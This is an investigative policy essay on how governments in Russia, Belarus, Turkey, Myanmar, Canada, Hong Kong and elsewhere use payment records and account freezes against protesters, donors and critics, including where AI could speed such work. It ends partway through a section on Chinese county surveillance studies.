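Chinese police have not explained how they search payment records, but a Russian official has described such a search in court. In December 2025 a court in St Petersburg tried the businessman Grigory Kunis for donating to the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded and Russia banned in 2021. An official from Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's financial intelligence unit, testified that the agency and law enforcement had investigated one merchant account to identify everyone who had sent it money. The court fined Kunis 350,000 roubles (about $4,640), according to *The 225 donor cases* (2026), an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona.

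### One merchant ID in Russia

The ban on Navalny's foundation took effect on 4 August 2021. The next day his team opened a new donation system through Stripe, an American payment processor, expecting that a foreign company would not answer the Russian government's requests for data. A setup error put part of the foundation's web address, WORLD.FBK.IN, on some donors' bank statements. The team soon fixed the error, but each payment also carried a merchant ID, a code identifying the recipient business, and the Russian banks had that code in their records.

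According to Mediazona's *76 criminal cases and counting* (2025), investigators took the ID from the first payments and asked the banks for every other payment that carried it. Rosfinmonitoring passed the names to the Interior Ministry and the FSB, the domestic security service. Officers then looked for evidence that each donor knew about the ban, such as earlier donations, social media posts or private messages about politics. One donor recalled police saying that they had orders to round up everyone who had funded the foundation.

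Prosecutors claim that a merchant ID belongs to only one recipient. Banking experts have repeated this in nearly identical words at trials in different regions. Mediazona found that one organisation can have several IDs over time, but nobody outside Stripe can check whether one ID ever covers several organisations.

Two donor cases reached the courts in 2022, four in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 131 in 2025. Nearly all the donations were made in the seven months before Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia in March 2022, so the increase came from the authorities putting more effort into old records. By April 2026 Mediazona had counted at least 225 criminal cases and 167 convictions. Courts fined 114 people, gave 24 suspended sentences, and sentenced 24 to prison (four in absentia) and five to compulsory labour. The fines totalled nearly 40 million roubles, about a hundred times the amount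 donated.

In October 2026 a Moscow court sentenced Sofya Rosenfeld, an ornithologist, to three and a half years for two transfers of 1,000 roubles (about $12) each. Her defence argued that the payments were automatic and she could not cancel them from an Arctic expedition. Rosfinmonitoring had already put her on its list of terrorists and extremists and frozen her accounts, according to Mediazona's *Russia turns on its scientists* (2026). The same month a court in Tomsk fined Alexander Lunev, a radio host, 570,000 roubles for donating 7,000 roubles five years earlier (Meduza's *Russian man who turned abandoned water tower into home fined 570,000 rubles* (2026)).

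In November the authorities took Anton Linkvist into custody over alleged donations to the foundation. Meduza's *Russia charges Moscow military gear retailer with 'financing extremist activity'* (2026) identifies Linkvist as the founder of a chain of military gear shops. Earlier defendants included a former central bank employee and a man who had given more than 10,000 roubles to a fund for the war in Ukraine. A classifier that flagged people who spend like dissidents would probably have ranked all three low. A search for payments to a known recipient finds them easily, because it doesn't depend on their other spending.

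### Donations through a middleman

Bank records do not always show who ultimately received the money. When Mediazona sent a donation to its own account on DonationAlerts, a service for tipping video streamers, the bank statement listed only the service.

In March 2026 Andrei Khoroshko went on trial in a military court over four donations worth 2,201 roubles (about $27) to Vyacheslav Maltsev, an exiled opposition blogger. VK Payment Solutions, a licensed Russian firm, had given investigators a DVD of every transfer ever made to Maltsev's DonationAlerts account. The DVD listed Khoroshko's IP address and email, and the transfer times matched records from Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, according to Mediazona's *Every tip you make* (2026). Khoroshko faced a possible life sentence on charges of financing terrorism and belonging to a terrorist organisation.

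The FSB has since used the same kind of record against a much larger group. On 12 June 2023 dozens of media outlets and bloggers held "You Are Not Alone", a fundraiser for political prisoners. The rouble donations went to a DonationAlerts wallet belonging to Maxim Katz, a political commentator, who passed the money to the broadcaster TV Rain. The Anti-Corruption Foundation received none of it, but investigators treated the donations as money for the foundation because its channels had helped broadcast the event.

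In the case against one donor to the 2023 fundraiser, Rosfinmonitoring established that 3,000 roubles (about $35) had gone from his card to the fundraiser's wallet. Sberbank supplied his account history, and VK Payment Solutions supplied a table of incoming payments. Investigators rebuilt the fundraiser's web page from an archive and hired a linguist to connect it to the foundation. They cited his saved posts and news subscriptions as evidence of his views, according to The Insider's *Russia to prosecute donors to 2023 fundraiser for political prisoners* (2026). He has left Russia and will probably be tried in absentia. Another donor received a large fine in the summer of 2026.

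The FSB has records of about 7,500 transfers to the wallet. Meduza's *More than 7,500 donors to a political prisoner fundraiser could face prosecution* puts the number of people at risk of prosecution at 7,519, while The Insider counts transfers and says the number of people is unclear. Only two criminal cases are known, though officers had investigated at least five other donors by November.

### Belarus

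In 2020, Belarusian security forces attacked people protesting a disputed presidential election. Supporters donated, mostly through Facebook, to funds for the victims, including By_help, which dated from 2017, and BYSOL, which Andrei Stryzhak founded in August 2020. From 2021 the authorities labelled such funds "extremist formations", and in practice they apply the label to earlier donations too, according to *77 people were convicted for donations* (2024), a report by the Belarusian human rights group Viasna.

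BelPol, an opposition group of former police officers, attributed about 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 to the state's financial investigators (Pozirk's *More than 100 Belarusians prosecuted for donations to opposition solidarity initiatives*). It also said investigators had opened many cases against "unidentified persons" after monitoring bank transactions, which suggests that they found the payments before they had suspects.

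Stryzhak thought, however, that leaked data on Belarusian bank cards most likely did not show who had received the donations. Interrogators could get that information from the donors. The Belarusian KGB summoned donors for a "conversation", and in most of the cases known to Viasna, the donors signed statements incriminating themselves. When one man denied donating to extremists, officers asked for his Facebook password.

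Many donors could pay to avoid prosecution. In early 2024, police in the Minsk region identified 260 people who had given a total of just over $5,000 and made them hand over more than $356,000 in "voluntary donations", about 70 times as much. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) says the usual demand is ten times the original donation, and that people who pay may still be convicted. By mid-2026, Viasna had counted at least 159 convictions over donations, and 46 of those prisoners had been pardoned (Reform.news' *Human Rights Defenders Report Number of People Convicted Over Donations in Belarus*). None of these accounts mentions machine learning.

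### Bank Asya in Turkey

Turkish prosecutors used deposits at a legal bank as evidence of terrorism. Bank Asya had links to the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who lived in the United States. After Gülen fell out with the Turkish government in 2013, the bank lost many deposits, and his followers moved money into it to keep it from failing. The state took control of the bank and its records in 2015. It closed the bank after the failed coup of July 2016, which the government blamed on Gülen. He denied involvement.

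Turkish prosecutors looked for Bank Asya customers who had deposited money after early 2014, when Fethullah Gülen was said to have called on supporters to help the bank. Turkey's top criminal court accepted that routine banking was not evidence of membership in Gülen's movement, but it allowed deposits made in response to the call as evidence. Many people who had moved their savings for ordinary reasons therefore had to explain the timing of their deposits.

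A Turkish court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to six years and three months in prison in 2017. The main evidence was alleged use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, and the courts cited a Bank Asya account and trade union membership as support. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the right to a fair trial, freedom of association and the rule against punishment without law. It objected that Turkish courts treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of guilt, without establishing what the person knew or intended. About 8,500 similar applications were pending. A Turkish court convicted Yalçınkaya again in 2024.

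It is unclear how many of the people convicted after the coup had Bank Asya deposits among the evidence against them. Finding the deposits required only a search by bank and date. Turkey also built a scoring tool, which Emre Turkut and Ali Yıldız described in a 2021 report for Statewatch, a civil liberties group. The "FETÖ-meter", named after the government's term for the movement, was a spreadsheet that scored military officers on dozens of criteria, including links to Bank Asya. Officials chose the criteria themselves rather than using machine learning, but the tool shows that a state can act on crude scores without proving they are accurate.

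### Mobile wallets in Myanmar

Resistance groups in Myanmar have raised money through mobile wallets such as KBZPay since the army seized power in February 2021. Many posted their wallet numbers online, which gave the authorities specific recipients to search for. Soldiers have also stopped people at checkpoints and looked through the payment apps on their phones, according to local news reports. These checks require no data analysis or cooperation from the wallet company.

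Myanmar's army has removed most legal obstacles to getting records from companies. Twelve days after the coup, it suspended the parts of a privacy law that restricted searches without a warrant. A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2025 requires service providers to store user data for up to three years. Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, describes a project to link identity records for up to 51 million people with data on their travel, phones and finances. An officer who scanned an identity card might then be able to see the holder's recent payments.

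The group attributes at least 1,657 arrests between March and May 2025 to "AI-powered targeting technology". This is the strongest claim about AI in any of these countries, but it does not show that AI found people through their payments. The group does not break down the arrests by type of data, and it describes only "potential" uses of AI for the government databases it lists. Its evidence is firmer for cameras that recognise faces and number plates. The number of people arrested over wallet transfers is also unknown.

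### Card purchases in Washington

Democracies can run similar searches. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Bank of America gave the FBI a list of customers who had used its cards in the Washington area between 5 and 7 January. The Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee reported in 2023 that the bank had done this voluntarily, without a court order or subpoena, and had moved customers who had ever bought a gun with its cards to the top of the list. The committee's Democrats questioned the reliability of one of the staff's main witnesses, the retired FBI analyst George Hill, but an FBI official also confirmed that the list existed.

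FBI director Christopher Wray replied that the sharing was lawful. He told the committee that the bureau had sent the information to its field offices, then recalled it to avoid the appearance of overreach. Fox News reported in 2021 that 211 customers met the search criteria and that agents interviewed one of them, who turned out to have done nothing wrong. No prosecution is known to have come from the list.

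The search used a place, three dates and a shopping history, and nobody has documented any use of machine learning in it. Financial institutions also received broader profiles. Kellerman describes a slide, allegedly made by the bank KeyCorp and circulated by the Treasury's FinCEN, that raised questions about medical debts and purchases of online video games and VPNs (services that hide a user's internet address). Millions of harmless people would fit such a profile. The main difference from Russia is that FBI officials later withdrew the list, and opposition politicians could question them about it in public.

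### A known recipient and a list of payers

| Case | Starting point of the search | Source of the records | Machine learning documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Navalny's foundation | One merchant ID | Banks, through Rosfinmonitoring | None |
| Russia, prisoners' fundraiser | One DonationAlerts wallet | Payment company and Sberbank | None |
| Belarus | Payments to known funds | Banks, then confessions and phones | None |
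| Turkey | One bank and a date | The bank, under state control | None, though the military used a scoring spreadsheet |
| Myanmar | Known wallets and phone checks | Phones and probably wallet companies | Face recognition, but none shown for payments |
| United States | One city and three dates | Bank of America | None |

Most of the authoritarian governments started with a recipient they had already declared illegal and searched for the people who had paid it. Almost everyone identified this way did make the payment, though many had done nothing illegal at the time.

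Machine learning may have been used in these cases even though the accounts don't mention it, because court files contain the proof against a defendant and police need not disclose what first drew their attention. At Kunis's trial, the Rosfinmonitoring official began by mentioning an FSB request about Kunis personally but did not explain what had prompted it. Belarus's "monitoring" of transactions could involve anything from a list of account numbers to a classifier. But the Russian investigators did not need a classifier once they had the merchant ID, nor did the authorities in Myanmar once they had a wallet number.

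### What AI would change

AI would save the most time after the search. Tens of thousands of people donated to Navalny's foundation during those seven months. If there were 20,000 donors, prosecutors had charged about one in 90 of them by April 2026. For each case, officers must gather bank statements, old posts and subscriptions to show what the donor believed. An AI agent could collect and summarise this material in minutes and draft the expert statements, which prosecutors already reuse almost word for word.

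AI analysis of payment data would speed up prosecutions only if a shortage of investigators is limiting them. Prosecutors have ten years to bring a charge of financing extremism, so they can take their time. The government may also prefer a few hundred visible cases to putting 20,000 teachers and programmers on trial.

AI could also help when the recipient is unknown. Suppose a banned fund with 500 known donors closes its account, and a new account soon receives money from 200 people, 40 of whom are on the old list. In a country with 50 million account holders, the expected overlap by chance would be about 0.002 people. A program that compared every account's payers with the old list would flag the new account immediately, without machine learning. But it would also flag a lawyer who defends the donors, a bookshop they like and perhaps their children's school. A model trained on the timing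 and size of payments might distinguish the fund from the bookshop. Ant's fraud model makes similar use of the links between customers. Even the simple comparison requires access to everyone's transfers, which Rosfinmonitoring has for Russian banks.

Joining databases would help most where one record is incomplete. Belarusian officers who had a record of a card payment to Facebook but didn't know who ultimately received the money could match the payment's time and amount against a fund's leaked list of donations. Russian investigators similarly compared Khoroshko's tips with Sberbank records. Ordinary software can match exact times and amounts. AI would help more with messy evidence, for example in deciding whether a nickname in a livestream's comments and an email address belong to the same person.

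AI cannot analyse payment records that the state never obtained. The organisers of "You Are Not Alone" believe that Russian agencies have no data on people who donated with foreign bank cards. They still advised those donors to avoid travelling to Russia or Belarus, because a border officer could find the donation on their phones.

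## Cases where governments froze the accounts of protesters and critics

Russian investigators started with payments and looked for the donors behind them. In an account freeze, officials start with a name, and a bank looks for that person's accounts. Officials need less evidence than a prosecutor does and can often act before bringing a charge. The best-documented freeze of protesters' accounts took place in a democracy, Canada, where a public inquiry, a parliamentary committee and two courts have examined it.

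### Canada's emergency order

In late January 2022, thousands of people calling themselves the Freedom Convoy occupied central Ottawa with hundreds of vehicles to protest Covid rules, including a new vaccination requirement for truck drivers entering Canada. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit, which carries more than C$390 million in trade a day. On 14 February the federal government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used before.

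The next day it issued the Emergency Economic Measures Order, which applied to "designated persons", meaning anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in the banned protests. Banks and other financial firms had to freeze these people's accounts. According to the Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), a briefing on the measure, the firms also had to check whether they held any designated person's property and report any they found to the RCMP (the federal police) or CSIS (the intelligence service). Government agencies could give the firms information about their customers.

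Superintendent Denis Beaudoin of the RCMP told MPs that Canadian police normally have to apply to a court to freeze someone's assets (openparliament.ca). The order removed that step and gave the firms legal immunity.

### How 57 names reached the banks

The RCMP collected names from the Ottawa police, the Ontario provincial police and its own investigations, and sent them directly to the financial firms. It included whatever identifying details it had, sometimes only a licence plate number. Between 15 and 23 February it named about 57 people and organisations. It also sent 170 Bitcoin addresses to cryptocurrency companies.

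Witnesses before a joint committee of the Parliament of Canada disagreed about who decided which accounts to freeze. Government witnesses said the banks acted independently, but Angelina Mason of the Canadian Bankers Association said they had no discretion over the names on the police list. The list had 57 names, so a bank only had to search its customer list for them. Banks also froze four or five accounts that were not on the police list. An official from FINTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit, said it had no part in the freezes, according to testimony published on openparliament.ca.

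Witnesses also gave different totals. The RCMP counted 257 frozen accounts, credit cards and other products. The finance ministry counted about 280, worth C$8 million (about US$6.3 million), including C$3.8 million held by one payment processor. The bankers' association counted about 180 bank accounts but valued them at C$8.3 million, which doesn't fit the ministry's total.

On 21 February the RCMP told the firms that it no longer believed the people it had named were taking part. By 24 February, after nine days at most, the emergency order no longer blocked anyone's money. The banks told a House of Commons committee that some accounts stayed frozen under separate court orders.

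Many Canadians feared that a small donation could get their accounts frozen. Officials said the police never gave the banks a list of donors, and a representative of the credit unions called stories of accounts frozen over a $25 gift "a little bit of hyperbole". About 133,000 Canadians had given to the convoy's first online fundraiser, and a hacker had leaked the names of many donors to the second. A bank could have checked such a list against its customers in an afternoon. The number of freezes stayed small because the order did not cover earlier donations and the police concentrated on people at the protests.

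### Whether the freezes ended the protest

Ministers and police chiefs told the parliamentary committee that the freezes had persuaded protesters to go home. Between 17 and 21 February, police arrested 196 people in Ottawa and removed 115 vehicles, after which the occupation was over.

It is hard to say how much the freezes contributed, because police carried out a large operation in the same week. Steve Bell, then head of the Ottawa police, said the most important new power was the power to keep people out of the city centre. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge the day before the government declared the emergency, and reopened the border crossing at Coutts, Alberta, on the day the order took effect. Nobody appears to have counted the drivers who left because of the freezes. The evidence that the freezes worked is mostly testimony from officials who had supported or carried out the policy.

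Neither the RCMP nor the Ontario police charged anyone with breaking the emergency rules, so people lost access to their money without a prosecutor having to prove they had taken part in a banned activity.

### The government's case

The Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026) presents the freezes as a way to end the blockades without force. On the morning of the declaration, police at Coutts had seized 14 firearms, and they charged four people with conspiracy to murder. The government feared that new blockades would replace the ones it cleared. It also argued that the order was not meant to gather evidence for trials, so the courts should not have required the safeguards of a criminal investigation, such as a warrant.

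Chrystia Freeland, then finance minister, said that going to court over each account could have taken days. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry, agreed with the government that the situation met the law's very high threshold and found the financial measures proportionate. Brendan van Niejenhuis, who represented the government at the inquiry, argues in National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach* that ministers had to predict what would happen, and that judges who know that no major violence followed may underrate how hard that was.

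These are good arguments for acting quickly, but weaker ones for leaving judges out altogether. The order could have let banks freeze an account at once and required a judge to review the decision within two or three days.

### What the courts decided

In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in declaring the emergency. He also found that the freezes and the sharing of account information violated section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects against unreasonable search and seizure. He acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight and said that someone in the ministers' position might well have made the same choice.

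The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed the government's appeal on 16 January 2026. It found that the emergency rules had criminalised whole protests, including people who were not breaching the peace. Most blockades had ended without the Emergencies Act, a point that Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) stresses. (The author of that legal blog had helped lawyers for one of the groups suing the government.)

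The appeal court took a narrower view than Mosley on bank accounts. According to the Attorney General of Canada, it held that the temporary freezes did not violate section 8 but the information sharing did. A bank had to tell the police about a customer's property whenever it had "reason to believe" that the customer was a designated person, a standard the court considered too lax. No judge or other neutral person approved the disclosure beforehand, the customer received no notice, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) describes the process in its own summary as "ad hoc and fraught with confusion".

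The government could not rely on the banks being private companies, because the court found that the order had "effectively deputized" them as agents of the RCMP, according to the law firm Lenczner Slaght's *Freedom Convoy* (2026). If this reasoning stands, it would also apply to a bank that ran a classifier over its customers on police orders.

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The court's timetable in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) allows written arguments until May 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year.

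### Nigeria after EndSARS

In October 2020 young Nigerians protested against the Special Anti-Robbery Squad (SARS), a police unit notorious for extortion and killings. On 4 November a federal court in Abuja let the central bank freeze the accounts of 19 people and one company for 90 days. The judge heard only the central bank, which said it was investigating possible terrorist financing. Several of the account holders had found their money blocked weeks earlier, so the order largely approved freezes already in place.

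The court lifted the freeze in February 2021, after the central bank and the account holders agreed to end the case. By then the street protests were long over, mainly because soldiers had opened fire on a crowd at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos on 20 October 2020.

The Feminist Coalition, which raised money for protesters' food, medical care and lawyers, had trouble with its ordinary payment channels and switched to Bitcoin. In February 2021 Nigeria's central bank ordered banks to close the accounts of customers who traded cryptocurrency. The central bank had other reasons for restricting cryptocurrency, including pressure on the naira, but the order also made it harder to raise money this way.

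### Hong Kong's newspapers and protest funds

Hong Kong's government has used freezes mainly against organisations. In December 2019 police alleged money laundering and froze about HK$70 million (US$9 million) that the group Spark Alliance had raised for arrested protesters. Rules accompanying the 2020 national security law let the secretary for security freeze property by written notice, without first asking a judge. The owner can then ask a court to lift the freeze.

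On 17 June 2021 about 500 police officers raided *Apple Daily*, a pro-democracy newspaper owned by Jimmy Lai, and the authorities froze HK$18 million belonging to three of its companies. Mark Simon, an adviser to Lai, said that the group had other money but that banks were rejecting payments into its accounts. Because it could not pay its staff, the paper printed its last issue on 24 June. In December *Stand News*, an online outlet, closed within hours of a police raid and a freeze of about HK$61 million.

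Freezing accounts stops a newspaper more easily than a protest, because a newspaper has to pay wages and bills every month, while a crowd can still gather if its organisers' bank cards don't work.

Freezes have also affected critics' relatives. In December 2020 Ted Hui, a Hong Kong opposition politician who had just gone into exile, found that HSBC had blocked his accounts and those of several family members. HSBC's chief executive, Noel Quinn, later told British MPs that the bank had to obey the police. HSBC is based in London, but it couldn't do business in Hong Kong while refusing police orders there.

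### One protest account in Indonesia

In August 2026 an Indonesian state-owned bank locked an account containing about 80 million rupiah (US$4,500). It belonged to an organiser of a group from Pati, in Central Java, that planned to demonstrate in Jakarta on 27 August. The group wanted the death penalty for corrupt officials and a law allowing the state to seize criminals' assets. The organiser said the money was a mix of personal savings and public donations.

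The bank confirmed that the police had asked for the block, but the police said they had only delayed the account's transactions. Kontan's *Embargo Dompet Demo* (2026), an editorial in a business newspaper, dismisses the distinction because the owner could not use the money either way. The difference may still matter legally, because Indonesia's money-laundering law lets investigators delay transactions for up to five working days, while a full block can last 30. A five-day delay is enough to disrupt a protest planned for the same week.

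The measure quickly became better known than the protest fund. Indonesians called for a boycott of the bank, and some deleted its app or withdrew their savings. The editorial warned that the anger could cause a new crisis.

### Two activists in Malaysia

On 10 September 2026, Malaysian authorities froze the personal accounts of Amir Hariri Abd Hadi and Chew Chuan Yang. They also froze the accounts of MANDIRI, a youth group that campaigns on corruption and democracy, and HAYAT, a group that works against the death penalty. The freezes threatened the groups' ability to pay their staff.

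The authorities used section 44(1) of the country's money-laundering law, which lets enforcement officers freeze property during an investigation. The order lapses after 90 days unless they bring a charge. Front Line Defenders' *Bank accounts of HRDs Amir Hariri Abd Hadi and Chew Chuan Yang* reports that by mid-September nobody had given the activists a reason for the freeze or called them in for questioning. Both had already learned they could not leave the country.

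The case began on 15 May, when an anonymous AI-generated video on TikTok accused MANDIRI of taking foreign money to destabilise the government. Someone reportedly filed a police complaint the same day, and two days later a government official called for a money-laundering investigation. The link between the video and the freeze is circumstantial. The video is the only documented use of AI in any of these cases, and it was used to accuse the group rather than to find it.

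### Russia's list

Canada's order lasted nine days, but Russia's system is permanent. Rosfinmonitoring, the financial intelligence unit that helped prosecutors find Navalny's donors, keeps a list of terrorists and extremists. Banks must freeze a listed person's accounts within 24 hours. The list has more than 15,000 names, according to Meduza's *Russia's financial watchdog proposes freezing bank accounts over partial matches* (2026). It includes Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, the novelist Boris Akunin and the political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann.

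All three live abroad and can bank elsewhere. The list does more damage to people still in Russia, such as the ornithologist Sofya Rosenfeld, whose accounts Rosfinmonitoring froze before a court sentenced her for her donations.

In September 2026 Rosfinmonitoring proposed extending the freezes to customers whose details partly match those of a listed person. Banks would halt these customers' transactions for five business days, and the authorities could extend the halt by a separate decision. Rosfinmonitoring would set the criteria for a match. It justified the change by saying that more than 800 people on the list have several recorded versions of their name or other details, which can help them avoid the restrictions.

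| Case | Legal basis | Number | Trigger | Court review | Result for the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2022 | Emergency order | About 257 accounts and other products | Taking part in the blockades | None beforehand; two courts later ruled against the government | Protest ended during a police operation |
| Nigeria, 2020–21 | Court order requested by the central bank | 20 account holders | Alleged terrorist financing | Judge heard only the central bank | Street protests had already ended |
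| Hong Kong, 2019–21 | Money-laundering and national security laws | About HK$149 million in three of the cases | Protest funds and critical news outlets | Possible after a national security freeze | Two news outlets closed |
| Indonesia, 2026 | Police request to the bank | One account | A planned protest | None reported | Calls to boycott the bank |
| Malaysia, 2026 | Money-laundering law | Two activists and two groups | No reason given, after claims of foreign funding | None beforehand | Groups' salaries and programmes at risk |
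| Russia, continuing | List of terrorists and extremists | More than 15,000 people | Inclusion on the list | Freeze can precede a verdict | No measured effect |

### Why governments reach for financial law

Governments freeze protest groups' money partly because they usually have a suitable law already. Laws against money laundering and terrorist financing let officials freeze money on suspicion, because a criminal who hears about an investigation can move it within minutes. FATF's international standards also require countries to be able to freeze terrorists' assets without delay.

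Financial accusations can also damage a critic's reputation. Pan, Xu and Xu argue in *Disguised Repression* that authoritarian governments often charge opponents with offences such as tax evasion or bribery, rather than political crimes, because non-political charges make dissidents look immoral and divide their potential supporters. Political charges, they argue, can turn dissidents into martyrs.

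In a 2022 survey experiment with 1,065 people in China, respondents thought worse of a dissident who faced a non-political charge, were less willing to protest on the dissident's behalf and were more supportive of the punishment. Regime critics became more likely to censor themselves. The researchers also analysed millions of posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, from before and after a crackdown on online critics in 2013. Critics with more followers were more likely to face non-political charges, and critics who faced such charges received less public sympathy. The Weibo result is a correlation, since officials chose whom to charge and with what, but it agrees with the experiment.

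Malaysia fits the theory best. The official who called for an investigation first alleged that MANDIRI's money was paying for street protests against the government. After public criticism, the official put more emphasis on misappropriation of funds, an accusation that makes the target look like a thief rather than a protester. Russia's list fits badly, because "extremist" is an openly political label. The comparison is also limited because Pan and her colleagues studied criminal charges rather than freezes. When a government freezes an account without stating a reason, the public has no alleged immoral act to disapprove of, which may be partly why the Indonesian freeze backfired.

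Payment records make disguised repression easier. Pan and colleagues argue that governments prefer real offences to invented ones, because the public can sometimes expose the invented ones. Years of bank statements can help governments find real offences. An activist may have failed to declare some income, or may have kept donations and personal savings in one account, as the organiser from Pati did. The police in Xinjiang may have searched Mayila Yakufu's records for such offences after detaining her.

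AI could help more with building a case against a critic than with freezing the account. An AI agent could read ten years of a critic's transactions and list every possible violation within minutes. The base rate of offences hardly matters, because the police already know whom they want and need only one offence that will stand up in court. Pan and her colleagues think that the time and money needed to build a credible case keep governments from doing this to every dissident. If AI reduced the time and money required, governments could extend the practice from famous critics to minor ones.

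### Near matches and borrowed accounts

To freeze an account, a government needs the owner's name and a bank that will comply. None of these governments is known to have used a classifier to choose its targets, and most of their lists were short enough to compile by hand. The bank's compliance matters more than its software. For example, Canadian cryptocurrency companies could block Bitcoin that they held for customers, but no company can freeze Bitcoin that the owner controls directly.

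Software matters more when the list is long and the spelling varies. Matching programs commonly count how many letters must change to turn one name into another, such as one for "Natalya" and "Natalia". The program then adds points for a shared date of birth, address or passport number, and reports a match when the score passes a cut-off. As with a classifier, a looser cut-off flags more of the people on the list but also more people who aren't on it.

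Suppose a woman on Russia's list has the same full name as 2,000 other adults. Their birthdays are spread over about 60 years, or 22,000 days, so the chance that any of them shares her exact date of birth is about 9%. If the rule required only the same name and year of birth, banks would halt payments for about 33 other people. Rare names would cause far fewer mistakes. But if the average person on the list had just two such near matches, banks would halt payments for 30,000 people by mistake, twice as many as the list contains, and a halt of five business days could make some of them miss a rent payment.

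AI could reduce these mistakes. A language model could compare addresses, employers and old spellings to judge whether two records describe the same person, much as AI agents have linked anonymous posts to their writers. AI could also help banks find listed people who use someone else's account. If a listed man starts using his sister's account, a name search won't find him, but her account may begin paying his rent and phone bill. A simple query can catch payments that exactly match his old ones, and a model trained on customers' habits might catch less obvious matches. Such matching would also flag relatives who were only helping with the bills, though officials might not regard that as a mistake in a country that treats such help as financing extremism.

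The other way to widen a freeze is to generate the names automatically. The RCMP sometimes had only a licence plate, which somebody had to connect to a bank customer. In an afternoon, AI could have read the plates of all the roughly 500 vehicles in central Ottawa from camera images, and ordinary database searches could have matched them to the vehicle register and the banks' customer lists. The matches would have included owners who had lent their trucks to someone else. The appeal court's objections to Canada's order would apply with more force to such a system, because nobody would have considered any of the names before the banks froze the accounts.

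## Whether digitally repressive governments last longer

A frozen account can disrupt a protest or close a newspaper within weeks, but any effect on how long a government lasts takes years to observe. Researchers have studied this by comparing countries and by comparing districts within China. They measured internet censorship, cameras and police databases rather than payment records, and much of this involved little or no AI.

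### Comparing dictatorships with one another

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, tested most directly whether digitally repressive governments last longer. They combined six ratings by country experts into one index of digital repression. The ratings cover how far a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, how far it filters and shuts down the internet, and whether it runs its own social media platforms. The index runs from about −1 to 3, with North Korea at the top. They compared the index with protests and regime collapses between 2001 and 2017.

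Within a given regime, a one-point rise in the index lowered the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so the effect was modest. One point is a large change, slightly more than one standard deviation across the sample.

When a government's digital repression score rose, torture and political killings tended to rise too. Frantz and colleagues conclude that surveillance helps a government decide whom to attack, while Xu expects it to make violent crackdowns less necessary. The statistics favour Frantz and colleagues, who found no sign that violence led to digital repression. But a government that suddenly felt threatened might censor the internet and torture more people in the same year, without one causing the other.

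The results on survival are weaker. On average, 3.7% of the regimes collapsed each year. When Frantz and colleagues compared regimes with one another, those scoring one point higher on digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. If digital repression caused that difference, a one-point increase would raise an average regime's chance of surviving ten years from 69% to 78%.

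The difference between regimes may have other causes. When a regime's own score rose, the estimated effect on its safety was close to zero and not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The difference between regimes also lost its statistical significance under two other standard methods. Saudi Arabia and North Korea score near the top of the index, but both regimes had lasted for decades before they had the internet.

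Digital repression could reduce protest without keeping governments in power noticeably longer. Protests brought down 23% of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017. If digital repression prevents about one protest year in eleven, as the estimates imply, and reduces collapses through protest in the same proportion, the yearly risk of collapse would fall only from 3.7% to about 3.6%. The effect would be larger if surveillance were best at stopping the protests most likely to bring down a regime, but these data cannot show whether it is.

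### Why a real effect would be hard to detect

The sample contains only 41 collapses over roughly 1,080 regime-years (a regime-year is one regime observed for one year). If half of these regime-years had heavy digital repression, and it cut the yearly risk of collapse by a third, from 4.5% to 3%, researchers would expect about 24 collapses without heavy digital repression and 16 with it. Chance typically shifts the gap between two such groups by about six, so a standard test would miss the effect about three times in four. Detecting the effect four times in five would require about 200 collapses, which would take more than 80 years at the recent rate.

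Governments also choose how much to spy on people, and threatened governments have more reason to do it. Suppose secure rulers face a 2% yearly risk of collapse and buy no surveillance, while insecure rulers face an 8% risk and buy a system that cuts it to 6%. A simple comparison would show governments with surveillance falling three times as often, even though the system works. The bias can also make surveillance look more effective than it is, since a rich and well-organised state can afford more of it and would probably last longer even without it. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for national income and technical capacity, which removes only part of the bias.

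Another difficulty is that experts score a country for a whole calendar year. Tunisia's score for 2011, for example, fell sharply after protesters overthrew its ruler that January. A careless comparison would treat the low score as a cause of the collapse. To avoid this error, Frantz and colleagues used each regime's score from the year before.

More recent work has mostly addressed other questions. The preprint *Digital Authoritarianism* compares the tools that different kinds of government prefer. Clarke and Johnson (2026), in *Factors that influence a country to exercise its capacity for digital repression*, examine why governments use the tools they have. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, trace how six governments developed and used AI systems, including Xinjiang's police platform and Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial recognition system. They found that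 governments in both democracies and autocracies had given administrative data to law enforcement. Payment records would reach the police the same way. But six case studies cannot show whether such systems keep governments in power.

### Surveillance in Chinese counties

Comparing places within one country provides far more observations than comparing countries. Xu used data on about 2,860 Chinese counties to test the theory that surveillance leads rulers to replace benefits with arrests. The study focused on the Golden Shield, a national police surveillance project whose first phase connected population databases to identity checks at places like hotels, internet cafés and railway stations.

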